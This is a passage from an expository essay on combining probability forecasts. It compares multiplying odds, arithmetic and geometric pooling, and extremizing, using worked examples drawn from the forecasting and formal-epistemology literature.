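Upco can even give two people a probability that both know to be impossible. Easwaran and colleagues describe a coin drawn from an urn that holds only fair coins and coins with a 2/3 chance of heads. Two people with independent evidence about which kind it is both give heads 60%. Applying Upco to their credences in heads gives 69%, which is more than 2/3. But if they give heads 60%, each must be 60% confident that the coin is biased. Applying Upco to those credences instead gives 69% for a biased coin, and so about 62% for heads. (The paper has 63%, apparently a slip.) More people with the same opinion would bring the probability of heads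 closer to 2/3 but never above it.

### Duplicated evidence

Upco treats every report as new evidence. Suppose three people with independent evidence are at 80%, 60% and 60%. Multiplying their odds gives 9 to 1, or 90%. Now suppose the two at 60% talk first and both move to 69%. If the third person then consults one of them, she gets 90%, as she should. If she consults both, she gets 95%, because each of their opinions already includes the other's evidence, so she counts it twice.

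Easwaran and colleagues suggest raising a person's odds to a power below 1 when others have some of the same evidence. In the example with three people, using a power of 1/2 for each of the two who talked brings the answer back to 90%. If five people's opinions are worth three independent ones, each person gets a power of 3/5. Easwaran and colleagues don't settle how to find these powers in general. The powers also weaken a person's private evidence, so dividing out the shared evidence is better when someone can estimate it.

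Giving an expert's report a power above 1 implies that the expert is too cautious about his own evidence, which is odd because such a power might seem right for an expert. If Ann is at 50% and gives Bob's report of 80% a power of 2, she moves to 94%. She trusts Bob more than an ordinary source, but she also thinks 80% is far too low for the evidence he has.

Agreement can be informative even when two people have the same evidence. If two diners each work out their share of a bill and both get $43, they should be more confident, because they are unlikely to have made the same mistake independently. Easwaran and colleagues argue that upco is suitable in such cases because the bill determines the answer.

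In another of their examples, two meteorologists study the same data, which support a probability of rain of either 60% or 40%. Each is 75% confident that 60% is the right reading, so each gives rain a probability of 55%. Their agreement makes the 60% reading 90% likely, which raises the probability of rain to 58%. Applying Upco directly to their probabilities of rain gives 60%, which they should reach only if they were certain of the 60% reading.

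### How the possibilities are divided

With more than two possibilities, upco's answer can depend on how we divide them. Suppose you have no idea when someone's birthday is, and Alice tells you that it is either 8 or 9 April, with 50% on each. If you apply upco to the yes-or-no question of whether it is 8 April, her 50% leaves you at 1/365. If you apply it to all 365 days, you correctly get 50%.

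The effect is less obvious in a race between three horses, A, B and C. Suppose two people both give B a probability of 1/3. Applying upco to the yes-or-no question of whether B wins gives 20%. Applying it to all three horses gives B 29% if both people give A 1/2 and C 1/6. If one of them swaps the probabilities for A and C, B gets 40%, because each person's evidence counts against the other's favourite.

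Some of this variation comes from the hidden starting point, which is 1/2 for two possibilities and 1/3 for three. Starting the yes-or-no version at 1/3 instead changes its answer from 20% to 33%. The remaining differences are reasonable, because the probabilities for A and C contain information that the probability for B doesn't.

Using more detailed opinions can make the result worse, however. Easwaran and colleagues imagine a hike with the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who famously couldn't tell an elm from a beech. His companion thinks a distant tree is twice as likely to be a spruce as a fir, while Putnam gives fir 30% and spruce 10%. Applying Upco to the individual species would make fir more likely than spruce, even though Putnam probably can't tell them apart. The companion should use Putnam's opinion only on whether the tree is deciduous or a conifer, and then divide the result among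 the species in her own proportions. In general, we should combine opinions about whatever the other person's evidence bears on, which for the coin from the urn is the type of coin rather than the toss.

### Unknown starting points

Upco's hidden 50% becomes a serious problem when nobody knows where the forecasters started, because the right answer depends so heavily on it.

Neyman and Roughgarden study a simple case in which the best way to combine forecasts depends on knowing the prior. Suppose a company has three divisions, each manager knows only their own division's profit, and all three know that a division earns $10 million on average. They forecast total profits of $33 million, $35 million and $28 million. Each forecast includes $20 million for the other two divisions, so we can add the forecasts, subtract $60 million, and get the exact total of $36 million. The average of the forecasts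 is $32 million. Someone who doesn't know the $10 million figure can't do better than the average in this type of case, by the worst-case measure that Neyman and Roughgarden use.

They also consider a broader class of cases, in which each additional expert's information tends to add less than the last. They score each rule by the share of the possible improvement over the prior that it is guaranteed to achieve. With five experts, averaging guarantees 34%, and no rule that uses only the forecasts can guarantee more than 36%. A rule that also uses the prior can guarantee 41%.

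The best solution is to ask each forecaster for their prior probability. If their priors differ, Dietrich's method of asking each person for two probabilities still works, but it needs a single prior for the group. That prior enters the calculation only once, however many forecasters there are, and Dietrich argues that it often has little effect when the combined evidence is strong.

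## Choosing between arithmetic and geometric averages

Multiplying odds is only safe with independent evidence and a known prior. Groups that have neither usually take an average instead. Linear pooling takes the weighted arithmetic mean of the probabilities:

pooled probability = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, so with equal weights each is 1/n. Geometric pooling, for a yes-or-no question, takes the weighted geometric mean of the odds, which amounts to averaging the log odds:

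pooled odds = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × … × oₙ^wₙ

With more than two possibilities, geometric pooling takes the geometric mean of the probabilities for each possibility and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Forecasts of 20% and 80% average to 50% by either method. The methods differ most when a forecast is close to 0% or 100%. For forecasts of 1% and 50%, the arithmetic mean is 25.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of 9%.

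### Pooling each question separately

Dietrich and List review a theorem that singles out linear pooling. If there are at least three possibilities, it is the only method that meets two conditions:

- The pooled probability of an event depends only on the forecasters' probabilities for that event.
- If all the forecasters have the same probabilities for everything, the group has them too.

To see why, suppose that A, B and C are the possible winners of an election. The group's probability for "A or B" must equal its probability for A plus its probability for B. Under the first condition, the group's probability for "A or B" depends only on each forecaster's total for the two, not on how they split it. So pooling the totals must give the same answer as pooling A and B separately and adding the results. Only a weighted sum always does this. The second condition makes the weights add up to 1.

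The weights must also be the same for every event. Suppose a group trusts one forecaster completely about A and another completely about B and C. If the first gives A 60% and the second gives B and C 40% each, the group's probabilities add up to 140%.

For a single yes-or-no question, geometric pooling also meets both conditions, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer the arithmetic mean.

With more possibilities, the first condition is useful because it prevents anyone from changing the group's probability of snow by adding a question about hail. Dietrich and List also object to it, since the group's probability for "snow or wind", for instance, should arguably depend on what the members think about snow and about wind, not just on their totals.

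### Updating before or after pooling

Suppose two forecasters assign a claim probabilities of 20% and 80%, and both then learn evidence that favours it 4 to 1. They could pool their probabilities and then update, or update first and then pool. Updating moves the first forecaster from 20% to 50% and the second from 80% to 94%.

| Method | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 80% | 72% |
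| Geometric mean of odds | 80% | 80% |

A method that always gives the same result in either order is called externally Bayesian. *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* (Genest, McConway and Schervish, 1986) credits the term to Madansky's 1964 work. Geometric pooling has this property because the evidence adds the same amount to everyone's log odds, and therefore to their average. Dietrich and List point out that without this property, someone who controls the release of information can influence the group. In this example, releasing the evidence before the vote gives 72%, and releasing it afterwards gives 80%.

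Genest and colleagues describe all the externally Bayesian methods and the further conditions under which such a method must be geometric. Dietrich and List find those conditions technical and not very compelling. Dietrich later gives a simpler set in *A theory of Bayesian groups*. A method must be geometric, with weights that add up to 1, if it is externally Bayesian, changes continuously with members' opinions, and leaves the group undecided between all the possibilities when every member is.

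In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew (2025) defend the arithmetic mean by questioning whether the weights should stay fixed. Suppose Daniel thinks that a horse called Sugar probably won yesterday's race, and Fang thinks she probably lost. They then learn that Sugar won. Daniel's forecast was better, so perhaps he should have more weight in the group's forecast for today's race.

The exact adjustment, from a theorem by Howard Raiffa, is to multiply each person's weight by the probability he or she gave to the new evidence, then rescale the weights to sum to 1. Suppose the 4-to-1 evidence had a probability of 80% if the claim is true and 20% if it is false. The forecaster at 20% then gave it a probability of 32%, and the one at 80% gave it 68%. With these weights, the average of 50% and 94% is 80%, the same result as pooling first and then updating.

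This fixes the arithmetic mean, but the group has to record how strongly each member expected each piece of evidence. An ordinary average of the latest forecasts doesn't include that information.

### Evidence that only one forecaster learns

External Bayesianity applies to evidence that everyone learns. Suppose only the forecaster at 20% learns the 4-to-1 evidence. She moves to 50%, the other forecaster stays at 80%, and their geometric average rises from 50% to 67%. Updating the pooled 50% on the same evidence would give 80%. The geometric average therefore gives her evidence only half its proper weight, as in the earlier k/n rule.

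Dietrich shows that no choice of weights solves both problems. Evidence that everyone learns counts exactly once only if the weights add up to 1. Evidence that only one person learns counts fully only if that person's weight is 1. To handle such evidence from anyone, every weight must be 1, which means multiplying the odds. He also proves that no other kind of pooling method can handle both types of evidence.

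The conflict disappears when evidence rules out some possibilities without changing the relative probabilities of the rest. Ruling out a possibility reduces its probability to zero, and zero raised to any positive power is still zero. Any geometric method that gives everyone a positive weight then updates the group correctly, whether one person or the whole group learns the evidence. Dietrich suggests that the conflict arises because groups assign probabilities to too few possibilities. A group that assigns probabilities only to tomorrow's weather can't represent a radio forecast of rain as ruling anything out, but it could if its possibilities also included what the radio might forecast.

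### Can an average match Bayes' rule?

*Support for Geometric Pooling* (Baccelli and Stewart, 2020) reviews a result showing that the arithmetic mean cannot always match supra-Bayesian pooling unless the forecasters always report the same probability. The result assumes that the forecasters have a common prior and that each has a positive weight.

The two forecasters in the earlier example always move from 50% to either 80% or 20%, using independent evidence. When the first says 80%, the second has a 68% chance of saying 80% and a 32% chance of saying 20%. The mean of their forecasts is therefore 80% in 68% of these cases and 50% in the rest, which averages to 70.4%. But the claim is true in 80% of these cases, because the first forecaster is calibrated.

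For the mean to be right overall, the second forecaster's reports would have to average 80% whenever the first says 80%. The same would have to hold for every other report, and with the forecasters swapped. Call their reports P and Q, and write E for an expected value. The two requirements imply that E[PQ] = E[P²] and E[PQ] = E[Q²], so

E[(P − Q)²] = E[P²] − 2E[PQ] + E[Q²] = 0

Their reports must therefore always be equal.

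Taking the geometric mean of the odds doesn't help here, because it also gives 80% or 50%. But Baccelli and Stewart prove that geometric pooling does match Bayes' rule if the forecasters pool over a detailed enough list of possible states of the world. They make four assumptions:

- The forecasters start from a common prior that gives every state a positive probability.
- Each forecaster's evidence rules out some states for certain, and never the true one.
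- Everyone knows what each forecaster might have learned.
- Each forecaster reports a probability for every state.

Suppose there are four equally likely states, numbered 1 to 4. One person learns that the true state is 1, 2 or 3, and another learns that it is 2, 3 or 4. Together they know that it is 2 or 3, so each of those states should have probability 1/2.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
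|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Second person | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Arithmetic mean | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Geometric pool | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The arithmetic mean leaves a third of the probability on states that one of the two people knows are false. The geometric pool gives those states zero probability, and rescaling moves their share to states 2 and 3. If the two people instead pool only their answers to "is it state 2?", both say 1/3 and the geometric pool is also 1/3.

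The theorem holds for any nonzero weights that add up to 1. Among the states that nobody has ruled out, each person's probabilities are in the same proportions as the prior, so any weighted geometric mean has those proportions too.

The theorem also covers the two forecasters who both say 80% on independent evidence. Suppose each has run a test that is right 80% of the time, and both tests were positive. There are eight states, because the claim can be true or false and each test can be positive or negative. Each forecaster rules out the four states in which their own test is negative. Pooling geometrically over the eight states gives the claim 94%, which is correct, while pooling only their probabilities for the claim gives 80%.

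### Objections to the geometric result

Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, reply that this is only limited support for the geometric mean, partly because other methods pass the same test. Harmonic pooling multiplies two people's probabilities for each state, divides the product by their sum, and rescales. In the four-state example, it also gives states 2 and 3 a probability of 1/2 each. So does a method that ignores everything in the other person's report except which states have zero probability. These methods agree with the geometric mean wherever the theorem applies, but not in general.

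They also point out that people may have different priors. Geometric pooling then gives the same result as pooling the priors and updating on everyone's evidence. Someone who only wants to learn from a colleague's evidence may prefer to keep her own prior.

Their most practical objection is that the method needs too much information. A forecaster whose test was positive has to report a probability for each of the eight states, including zero for the four in which the test is negative. Those zeros reveal her test result, which she could more easily have reported directly.

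Pettigrew and Weisberg find geometric pooling more useful when people report opinions about an unknown chance, such as a coin's bias. Suppose two people start with the same prior. One sees 70 heads in 100 tosses, and the other sees 30 heads in a different 100. The arithmetic mean of their opinions has two peaks, near 30% and 70%, and gives very little probability to a bias near 50%, the share of heads in the combined data. The geometric mean has a single peak at 50%, but it is too wide, because it is what one person would believe after seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses, and the pair have seen 100 heads in 200.

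When 50 people pool geometrically, each toss counts for only a fiftieth of its true value. This explains why, in simulations by the philosopher Igor Douven, groups that pooled this way did better if their members overreacted to their own coin tosses. Pettigrew and Weisberg show that the best response in a group of 50 is for each member to treat one head as 50 heads before pooling.

Multiplying the two people's opinions about the coin's bias would count all 200 tosses. But if they later toss the coin again and multiply their opinions again, the first 200 tosses would count twice. Geometric pooling keeps the proportion of heads right however often they repeat it, though it makes the sample look too small.

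### Betting as a group

In *Groupthink*, Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014) argue that a group that averages its probabilities can accept bets that are certain to lose money. In one example, half of a company's board gives an anvil factory a 2/3 chance of success and a balloon factory a 1/3 chance, and the other half reverses these probabilities. Everyone thinks the two outcomes are independent, and the company bets according to the board's average probabilities.

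A broker offers a bet that costs $20,000 and pays $37,000 if exactly one factory succeeds. Every board member gives this a probability of 5/9, so the bet has an expected profit of about $560, and the company accepts. The anvil factory then fails. The broker offers a second bet, which costs $18,000 and pays $37,000 if the balloon factory fails too. The board members' average probability for that is 1/2, so the expected profit is $500, and the company accepts again. It has now paid $38,000, and exactly one of the bets will pay $37,000, so it is certain to lose $1,000. If the anvil factory had succeeded, the broker would have offered a second bet that the balloon factory would succeed too, with the same result.

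The board loses because it averages its members' opinions again after the news. If it had averaged them at the start and then updated, its probability of the balloon factory failing would have dropped to 4/9 when the anvil factory failed, and it would have refused the second bet. Raiffa's adjustment also gives 4/9, because it doubles the weight of the members who expected the anvil factory to fail relative to the others.

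Geometric pooling over the four combinations of success and failure gives each a probability of 1/4. The chance that exactly one factory succeeds is then 1/2, and the company refuses the first bet. This avoids the loss, but it overrules the whole board, since every member thought the bet was good. Russell and colleagues prove that some overruling is unavoidable. For two people, no pooling method can treat them equally, give the same result whether they learn an event before or after pooling, and always keep a probability they agree on.

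The board would still lose money if it applied geometric pooling only to the question of whether exactly one factory will succeed. Everyone gives this a probability of 5/9, so the board would take the first bet and then the second.

The argument shows that a group's probabilities should be consistent over time, but not that the group should use geometric averaging. Russell and colleagues note that a group could also satisfy their updating condition by choosing a prior at the outset and considering only which possibilities its members rule out. Such a group would avoid the broker's trap but learn little from its members.

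### Where the arithmetic mean does better

The arithmetic mean gives the same answer however we divide up the possibilities. In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew, two people both give no rain a probability of 1/2. One gives heavy rain 1/6 and light rain 1/3, and the other gives heavy rain 1/3 and light rain 1/6. Geometric pooling gives no rain 50% if the only options are rain and no rain, but 51.5% if heavy and light rain are separate options. The arithmetic mean is 50% in both cases.

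The arithmetic mean also handles zeros better. In geometric pooling, one person who says 0% takes the group to 0%, and the result is undefined if someone else says 100%. Probabilities close to zero have a milder effect. If nine people say 50% and one says one in a million, the geometric mean of the odds gives 20%, while the arithmetic mean is 45%. Letting one person override the group is right if that person has proof, as Baccelli and Stewart assume, but dangerous if the zero comes from rounding or overconfidence. However, the arithmetic mean stays at 45% even if the tenth person knows that the claim is false.

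There is a better reason to use the arithmetic mean when each forecaster estimates a rate from separate cases. Suppose one sees an event in 10% of 1,000 cases and another sees it in 30% of a different 1,000. Together they saw it in 20% of 2,000 cases, which is the arithmetic mean of their estimates. The geometric mean of the odds gives 18%. If the samples differ in size, the weights should be proportional to the number of cases.

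Elkin and Pettigrew also argue from expected accuracy. Under the Brier score and many similar measures, if a group's probabilities are not a weighted arithmetic mean of its members' probabilities, there is an alternative that every member expects to be more accurate. In the rain example, both people expect 50% to be more accurate than 51.5%. This is a good argument when the members have to stand behind the group's figure as a summary of their opinions, which is the use Elkin and Pettigrew have in mind. It is a bad guide to combining evidence, because each member judges accuracy without the others' evidence. Two forecasters at 80% with independent evidence would both expect 80% to be more accurate than 94%.

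When one of two experts knows everything the other knows and more, but nobody can tell which, the right answer is an arithmetic mean of their probabilities, weighted by how likely each expert is to be the better-informed one. This is because we would adopt the better-informed expert's probability if we knew who that was. The experts' reports are evidence about who is better informed, so the weights are rarely equal and an unweighted mean is rarely right.

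Weatherson calculates the answers for the earlier marble example, when one expert sees a jar of twenty marbles and the other sees only ten of them. The second expert is better informed because fewer marbles could be the marked one.

| Reports | Arithmetic mean | Correct probability | Weight on the report further from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 55% | 56% | 61% |
| 30% and 60% | 45% | 35% | 84% |
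| 70% and 80% | 75% | 79% | 92% |
| 50% and 80% | 65% | 80% | 99% |

The more extreme report probably comes from the expert who saw ten, because a smaller jar is more likely to be very uneven. Equal weights are right only when the reports are equally far from 50%, such as 40% and 60%. Weatherson's rule of thumb is to follow the expert whose view is clearly stronger, and otherwise to take the geometric mean.

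### Matching the method to the situation

| Situation | Method |
|---|---|
| Everyone has the same evidence but interprets it differently | Geometric mean of the odds |
| Forecasters have independent private evidence and a known common prior | Multiply the odds and correct for the prior |
| Forecasters have ruled out different possibilities for certain | Share what they have ruled out, or pool geometrically over all the states |
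| Forecasters estimate a rate from separate sets of cases | Arithmetic mean, weighted by the number of cases |
| One expert has all of the other's evidence and more, but nobody knows which | Follow the report clearly further from the prior |
| The group needs a summary that its members can stand behind | Arithmetic mean |
| Someone reports 0% or 100% without proof | Ask for a revised figure, or use the arithmetic mean |

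## Deciding how far to push an average away from the starting point

Averaging log odds gives a piece of evidence that only one of n forecasters holds a weight of 1/n. Extremizing tries to make up for this by moving the average further from the starting point:

pooled log odds = prior log odds + a × (average log odds − prior log odds)

Setting a = 1 gives the plain average, which is right when everyone has the same evidence. Setting a = n is equivalent to multiplying the odds and correcting for the prior, which is right when all the evidence is private and conditionally independent. If three forecasters start from 50% and all say 70%, the pooled figure is 70% with a = 1, 84% with a = 2 and 93% with a = 3.

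Many published methods push the average away from 50%, whatever the prior. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2019) argues that the push should start from the prior. In its example, rain falls in Phoenix, Arizona, on about 10% of days, so a forecast of 40% is more extreme than one of 30%. Suppose two forecasters with independent evidence both say 30%. Each has seen signs of rain, since 30% is above the prior. Pushing their average away from 10% with a = 2 gives the correct figure of 62%, whereas pushing it away from 50% gives 16%.

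### Choosing the factor from the overlap

Suppose any two forecasters share a fraction c of their evidence, measured by how much it makes their log odds vary from question to question. If the log likelihood ratios of the evidence are normally distributed among true claims and among false ones, the best factor is

a = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)c)

This is the earlier formula for the effective number of independent forecasters, with c replacing the error correlation. Lichtendahl and colleagues get the same expression for the total weight on a group of interchangeable experts, where c is the correlation between what the experts know.

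| Forecasters | Nothing shared | c = 0.25 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.75 | Everything shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.60 | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.08 | 1.82 | 1.29 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 3.88 | 1.98 | 1.33 | 1 |

In a large group, the factor depends mostly on the overlap, c, and it can never exceed 1/c. If a hundred forecasters share even 1% of their evidence, the factor drops from 100 to about 50.

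### The partial information model

Satopää and colleagues derive a factor from a more detailed model of what each forecaster sees. In the model, a very large number of small facts each count for or against an event, which happens if their total is positive. Each forecaster sees the total of only a fraction δ of the facts and works out the probability that the full total is positive. A forecaster who sees no facts says 50%, and one who sees them all is certain and correct. Any two forecasters have a proportion λ of their facts in common.

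The model uses probits instead of log odds. The probit of a probability is the point on a standard bell curve with that much of the curve below it, so 50% has a probit of 0 and 84% a probit of about 1. For forecasters who all see equally much, the best pool of their forecasts multiplies the average probit by

γ × √(1 − δ) ÷ √(1 − γδ), where γ = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)λ)

For two forecasters, this gives:

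| Facts in common (λ) | Each sees 10% of the facts | Each sees 30% | Each sees 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.12 | 2.65 | 4.69 |
| Half | 1.36 | 1.44 | 1.56 |
| 90% | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.08 |
| All | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Some of these factors are greater than the number of forecasters. If two people each see a separate 30% of the facts and both say 80%, the pooled figure is 99%, whereas multiplying their odds gives 94%. The pooled figure is higher because separate facts are unrelated in this model. When one forecaster says 80%, the other is as likely to be below 50% as above it, so their agreement is less likely than it would be with conditionally independent evidence. In the earlier example of two accurate tests, when one forecaster said 80%, there was a 68% chance that the other did too.

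Satopää and colleagues also compare the average probit with the probit forecast of someone who has all the group's information. The ratio of the informed forecast to the average can take any value, depending on the question, and is negative when the average is on the wrong side of 50%. Unless everyone has the same information, the ratio is above 1 more often than below, so a small push is more likely to help than to hurt.

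We can even estimate δ and λ from the forecasts on a single question, because better-informed forecasters tend to be further from 50% and forecasters with more facts in common tend to be closer together. This works only if the forecasts differ due to the forecasters' information, since people who copy one another also give similar forecasts and overconfident people also give extreme ones.

### Shared evidence gets pushed too

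The factor a applies to the whole average, so evidence that k of n forecasters hold gets a weight of a × k/n. The earlier example from Satopää shows this trade-off, since the best weights for two experts counted their shared evidence 4/3 times and their private evidence 2/3 times.

The trade-off gets worse in larger groups. Suppose there are ten forecasters, and half of each one's evidence is shared by the whole group and half is private. The best factor is 1.82, which raises the weight on each private piece only from 0.10 to 0.18 while raising the weight on the shared evidence from 1 to 1.82.

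Extremizing can push the average the wrong way when the shared and private evidence point in opposite directions. Suppose ten forecasters start from 50% and have all read a report that favours a claim 4 to 1. Each also has independent private evidence that counts 1.25 to 1 against it. They all arrive at odds of 3.2 to 1, or 76%. Extremizing with a factor of 1.82 raises this to 89%. But the ten private pieces of evidence together count more than 9 to 1 against the claim, so the right figure is 30%.

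A better starting point solves this. The common report supports odds of 4 on its own, and every forecaster is below that. Starting from the public odds of 4 instead of the prior odds of 1, we can use the full factor of ten:

4 × (3.2 ÷ 4)¹⁰ = 0.43, or 30%

This is the earlier public-odds formula written as a form of extremizing. When someone can estimate the public odds well, using the formula is much better than choosing a compromise factor.

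### Forecasts that differ because of noise

The main defence of plain averaging is that forecasters may disagree because they make mistakes, not because they know different things. If ten people read the same 4-to-1 report and their misreadings cancel out, averaging their log odds gives the correct 80%. Extremizing with a = 2 would give 94%.

According to Satopää, differences between forecasts call for opposite treatment depending on whether they reflect error or information. Averaging treats them as error to be removed. Pools based on the partial information model treat them all as information, so they overfit when some of the differences are mistakes. As a group grows, its average approaches the typical forecast its members would make without random error. Someone with all the members' evidence might make a much more extreme forecast.

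Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) separate these causes with a model in *Bias, Information, Noise*. Bias is error in the same direction across forecasts, information is variation that tracks what happens, and noise is variation unrelated to what happens. They applied the model to forecasting tournaments and found that training, teamwork and selecting talented forecasters all improved accuracy partly by reducing noise.

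Noise is easy to add to the factor formula. If v is the variance that noise adds to one forecaster's log odds, divided by the variance that comes from evidence, then

a = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)c + v)

With ten forecasters who share half their evidence, the factor is 1.82 without noise, 1.54 if noise and evidence contribute equally, and 1.05 if noise contributes four times as much. If they share all their evidence and noise contributes as much as evidence, the factor is 0.91, so the average should move slightly back towards the prior.

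Pushing the average outwards helps only if v is less than (n − 1)(1 − c). For ten forecasters who share 90% of their evidence, v must be below 0.9. For a hundred such forecasters, it only has to be below 9.9, because averaging cancels noise but leaves private evidence diluted. To defend plain averaging in a large group, one therefore mainly has to show that its members have almost the same evidence, not just that they are noisy.

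Noise can also be a reason to extremize an arithmetic mean. Suppose everyone's evidence supports 90%, but half the group misreads it as 50% and the other half as 99%, which are roughly equal errors in log odds. Averaging the log odds gives about 90%, but the mean of the probabilities is only about 74%. A forecast that should be 90% can be at most 10 points too high but much further too low, so random errors pull the mean towards 50%. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) give this as one of the two reasons in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*. The other is that each forecaster sensibly stays cautious about evidence they haven't seen, though others in the group may have seen it. Only the second reason applies to averages of log odds.

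### The Good Judgment Project

Much of the evidence for extremizing comes from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of people to forecast world events in a tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, began in 2011. Satopää and colleagues report that extremizing generally improved the project's averages. But averages seemed to need less extremizing when the forecasters rated their expertise more highly, and those from teams of "superforecasters", the top 1% of forecasters each year, often needed little or none.

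Satopää and colleagues attribute this to the superforecasters knowing a great deal and working together, so that each forecast already included most of the team's information. The sharing is the important part, because the table for two forecasters shows that knowing more raises the factor if the overlap stays the same. But people who each know nearly everything relevant must know mostly the same things.

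Even a little extremizing can improve accuracy. Satopää and colleagues applied their model to the forecasts of 44 superforecasters on 123 questions from the tournament's second year, estimating the overlap separately for each question. The model's Brier score was 0.123, lower than the average probit's 0.128.

These are historical results for particular forecasters and questions. A factor fitted to strangers working alone would be too large for the same people after a month of discussing the questions, because they would have shared their private evidence.

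### Pulling an average back towards the prior

Lichtendahl and colleagues show that the right answer can also be closer to the prior than the average is. In one of their examples, two experts estimate the chance that a borrower will default. Their prior treats every default rate as equally likely. Each has seen the outcome of one past loan that the other hasn't, and both have seen the outcome of a third. The first expert saw two defaults and says 75%. The second saw one default and one repayment and says 50%.

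The two reports average 62.5%. Both of the first expert's loans defaulted, so the shared loan was a default and the second expert's private loan must have been the repayment. The three loans therefore include two defaults and one repayment, which gives a probability of 60%. The average is higher because it corresponds to one more default than repayment in two loans, which is stronger evidence for a high default rate than the same difference in three. If the second expert had also said 75%, all three loans would have been defaults, and the correct probability would be 80%, further from the prior than the 75% average.

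When experts estimate a rate from private cases only, Lichtendahl and colleagues find that the average always needs pushing outwards. Each report includes the prior, so an average gives the prior too much weight. If each of n experts has seen m cases, and the prior is worth M cases, their formula implies that the factor on the ordinary mean is

n(M + m) ÷ (M + nm)

The earlier prior, which treats every rate as equally likely, has as much weight as two observed cases. If two experts have each seen one case, the distance between their average and the starting point should be multiplied by 1.5. If each has seen 1,000 cases, the factor is only 1.001, because the prior hardly affects their reports.

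When experts share evidence, they have fewer separate cases in total, so their combined evidence is weaker and the factor for adjusting the average is smaller. An average is most likely to need pulling back toward the starting point when the experts share much of their evidence and their reports differ.

It can also happen without any shared evidence if the prior is far from 50% and the average is an arithmetic mean. Suppose two forecasters start from 10%, see independent evidence, and move to 40% and 2%. Their mean is 21%, but multiplying their odds and dividing by the prior odds gives 11%. The 2% forecast is strong evidence against the event, and the arithmetic mean barely reflects it. Averaging the log odds gives 10.4%, and pushing that average away from the prior with a = 2 gives the correct 11%.

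### Factors for an unknown overlap

If nobody knows the overlap, we can look for a factor that does tolerably well whatever it is. Neyman and Roughgarden consider two extremes for forecasters who estimate a quantity. If their information is completely independent, the mean should move n times as far from the prior. If it is identical, the mean should stay where it is. A factor of d achieves a share 1 − (n − d)²/n² of the possible improvement over the prior in the first case and 1 − (1 − d)² in the second. The two shares are equal when

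d = 2n ÷ (n + 1)

For ten forecasters, d is 1.82, which gives 33% of the possible improvement in either case. This is the same factor found earlier for ten forecasters who share half their evidence. In both formulas, not knowing whether people share all or none of their evidence gives the same factor as knowing they share half.

Neyman and Roughgarden also find a factor for pushing the arithmetic mean away from a known prior in the earlier class of cases, where each additional expert tends to add less than the last. The factor is 1.29 for two experts, 1.53 for five and 1.62 for ten, and it approaches 1.73 as the group grows. They note that this is in line with earlier empirical findings. With two experts, using the factor guarantees 76% of the possible improvement over the prior, which is the most any method can guarantee. The plain mean guarantees 71%.

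These guarantees don't cover evidence that is useful only in combination, as in the earlier example of two people who always say 50% but together know the answer. No factor helps there, because their average always equals the starting point.

Extremizing helps less when the prior is also unknown. *Robust forecast aggregation* (2018), by Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky, studies two experts with conditionally independent evidence. One of its methods guesses that the prior is the average of the two reports, then applies the exact rule for combining them. For reports of 60% and 80%, the guess is 70% and the combined figure is 72%. Two reports of 80% combine to 80%. According to Chen and colleagues, this method's worst-case regret is 0.0260, and no method can get below 0.0225.

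Chen and colleagues study a harder version, in which the experts' evidence concerns a hidden condition that affects the probability of the event without settling it, as humidity does for rain. Their rule gives each expert's log odds a weight of 0.585, which is equivalent to extremizing from 50% with a = 1.17, so two reports of 80% become 84%. If the experts started from 50% and the hidden condition settled the event, the right figure would be 94%. The rule therefore loses a lot of accuracy in favourable cases in order to limit the error in bad ones.

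In the rule's worst case, the event has a probability of either 21% or 100%, depending on the hidden condition, and each expert reports either 21% or 87%. An expert reports 21% only after learning for certain that the condition is unfavourable, so if one reports 21% and the other 87%, the right figure is 21%, but the rule gives 58%. Chen and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee a regret below 0.0234, so their 0.0255 is close to the best possible. With their method, knowing the prior would reduce the guaranteed regret to 0.0228 at best.

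### Detecting a wrong factor or starting point

A record of resolved questions can show whether the factor was too small or too large. If it was too small, events the group put at 70% will have happened more than 70% of the time, and events it put at 30% less than 30% of the time. If it was too large, events the group put at 90% will have happened less than 90% of the time, and events it put at 10% more than 10% of the time.

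A wrong starting point tends to make high and low forecasts wrong in the same direction. In the Phoenix example, pushing away from 50% gave 16% on days when the chance of rain was 62%. It would also make forecasts near the base rate too low. If both forecasters said 10%, the base rate, they would have learned nothing, but pushing their average away from 50% by a factor of 2 would turn it into 1%.

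With enough resolved questions, we can estimate both numbers at once by logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes:

log odds of the event = b + a × average log odds

The slope a is the factor by which to push the average away from the starting point. In the extremizing formula, the intercept b equals 1 − a times the starting log odds, so the starting log odds are b ÷ (1 − a). A slope of 2 and an intercept of 2.2 imply starting log odds of −2.2, or a probability of 10%. When a is close to 1, the starting point is hard to estimate, but it also makes little difference to the result.

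If a shared bias makes everyone's log odds too high by the same amount, the regression lowers the intercept to compensate, so the implied starting point is no longer the forecasters' real prior. The adjusted intercept still corrects forecasts on later questions with the same bias. Without that correction, extremizing multiplies the bias by the factor a.

A small record of forecasts gives little help in choosing the factor. If 40 independent events each have a true chance of 90%, the number that happen will typically differ from the expected 36 by about two. If the true chance were 85%, we would expect 34, so we can't reliably use 40 forecasts of 90% to tell a well-chosen factor from one that is somewhat too large.

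## Testing the pooling rules on resolved forecasts

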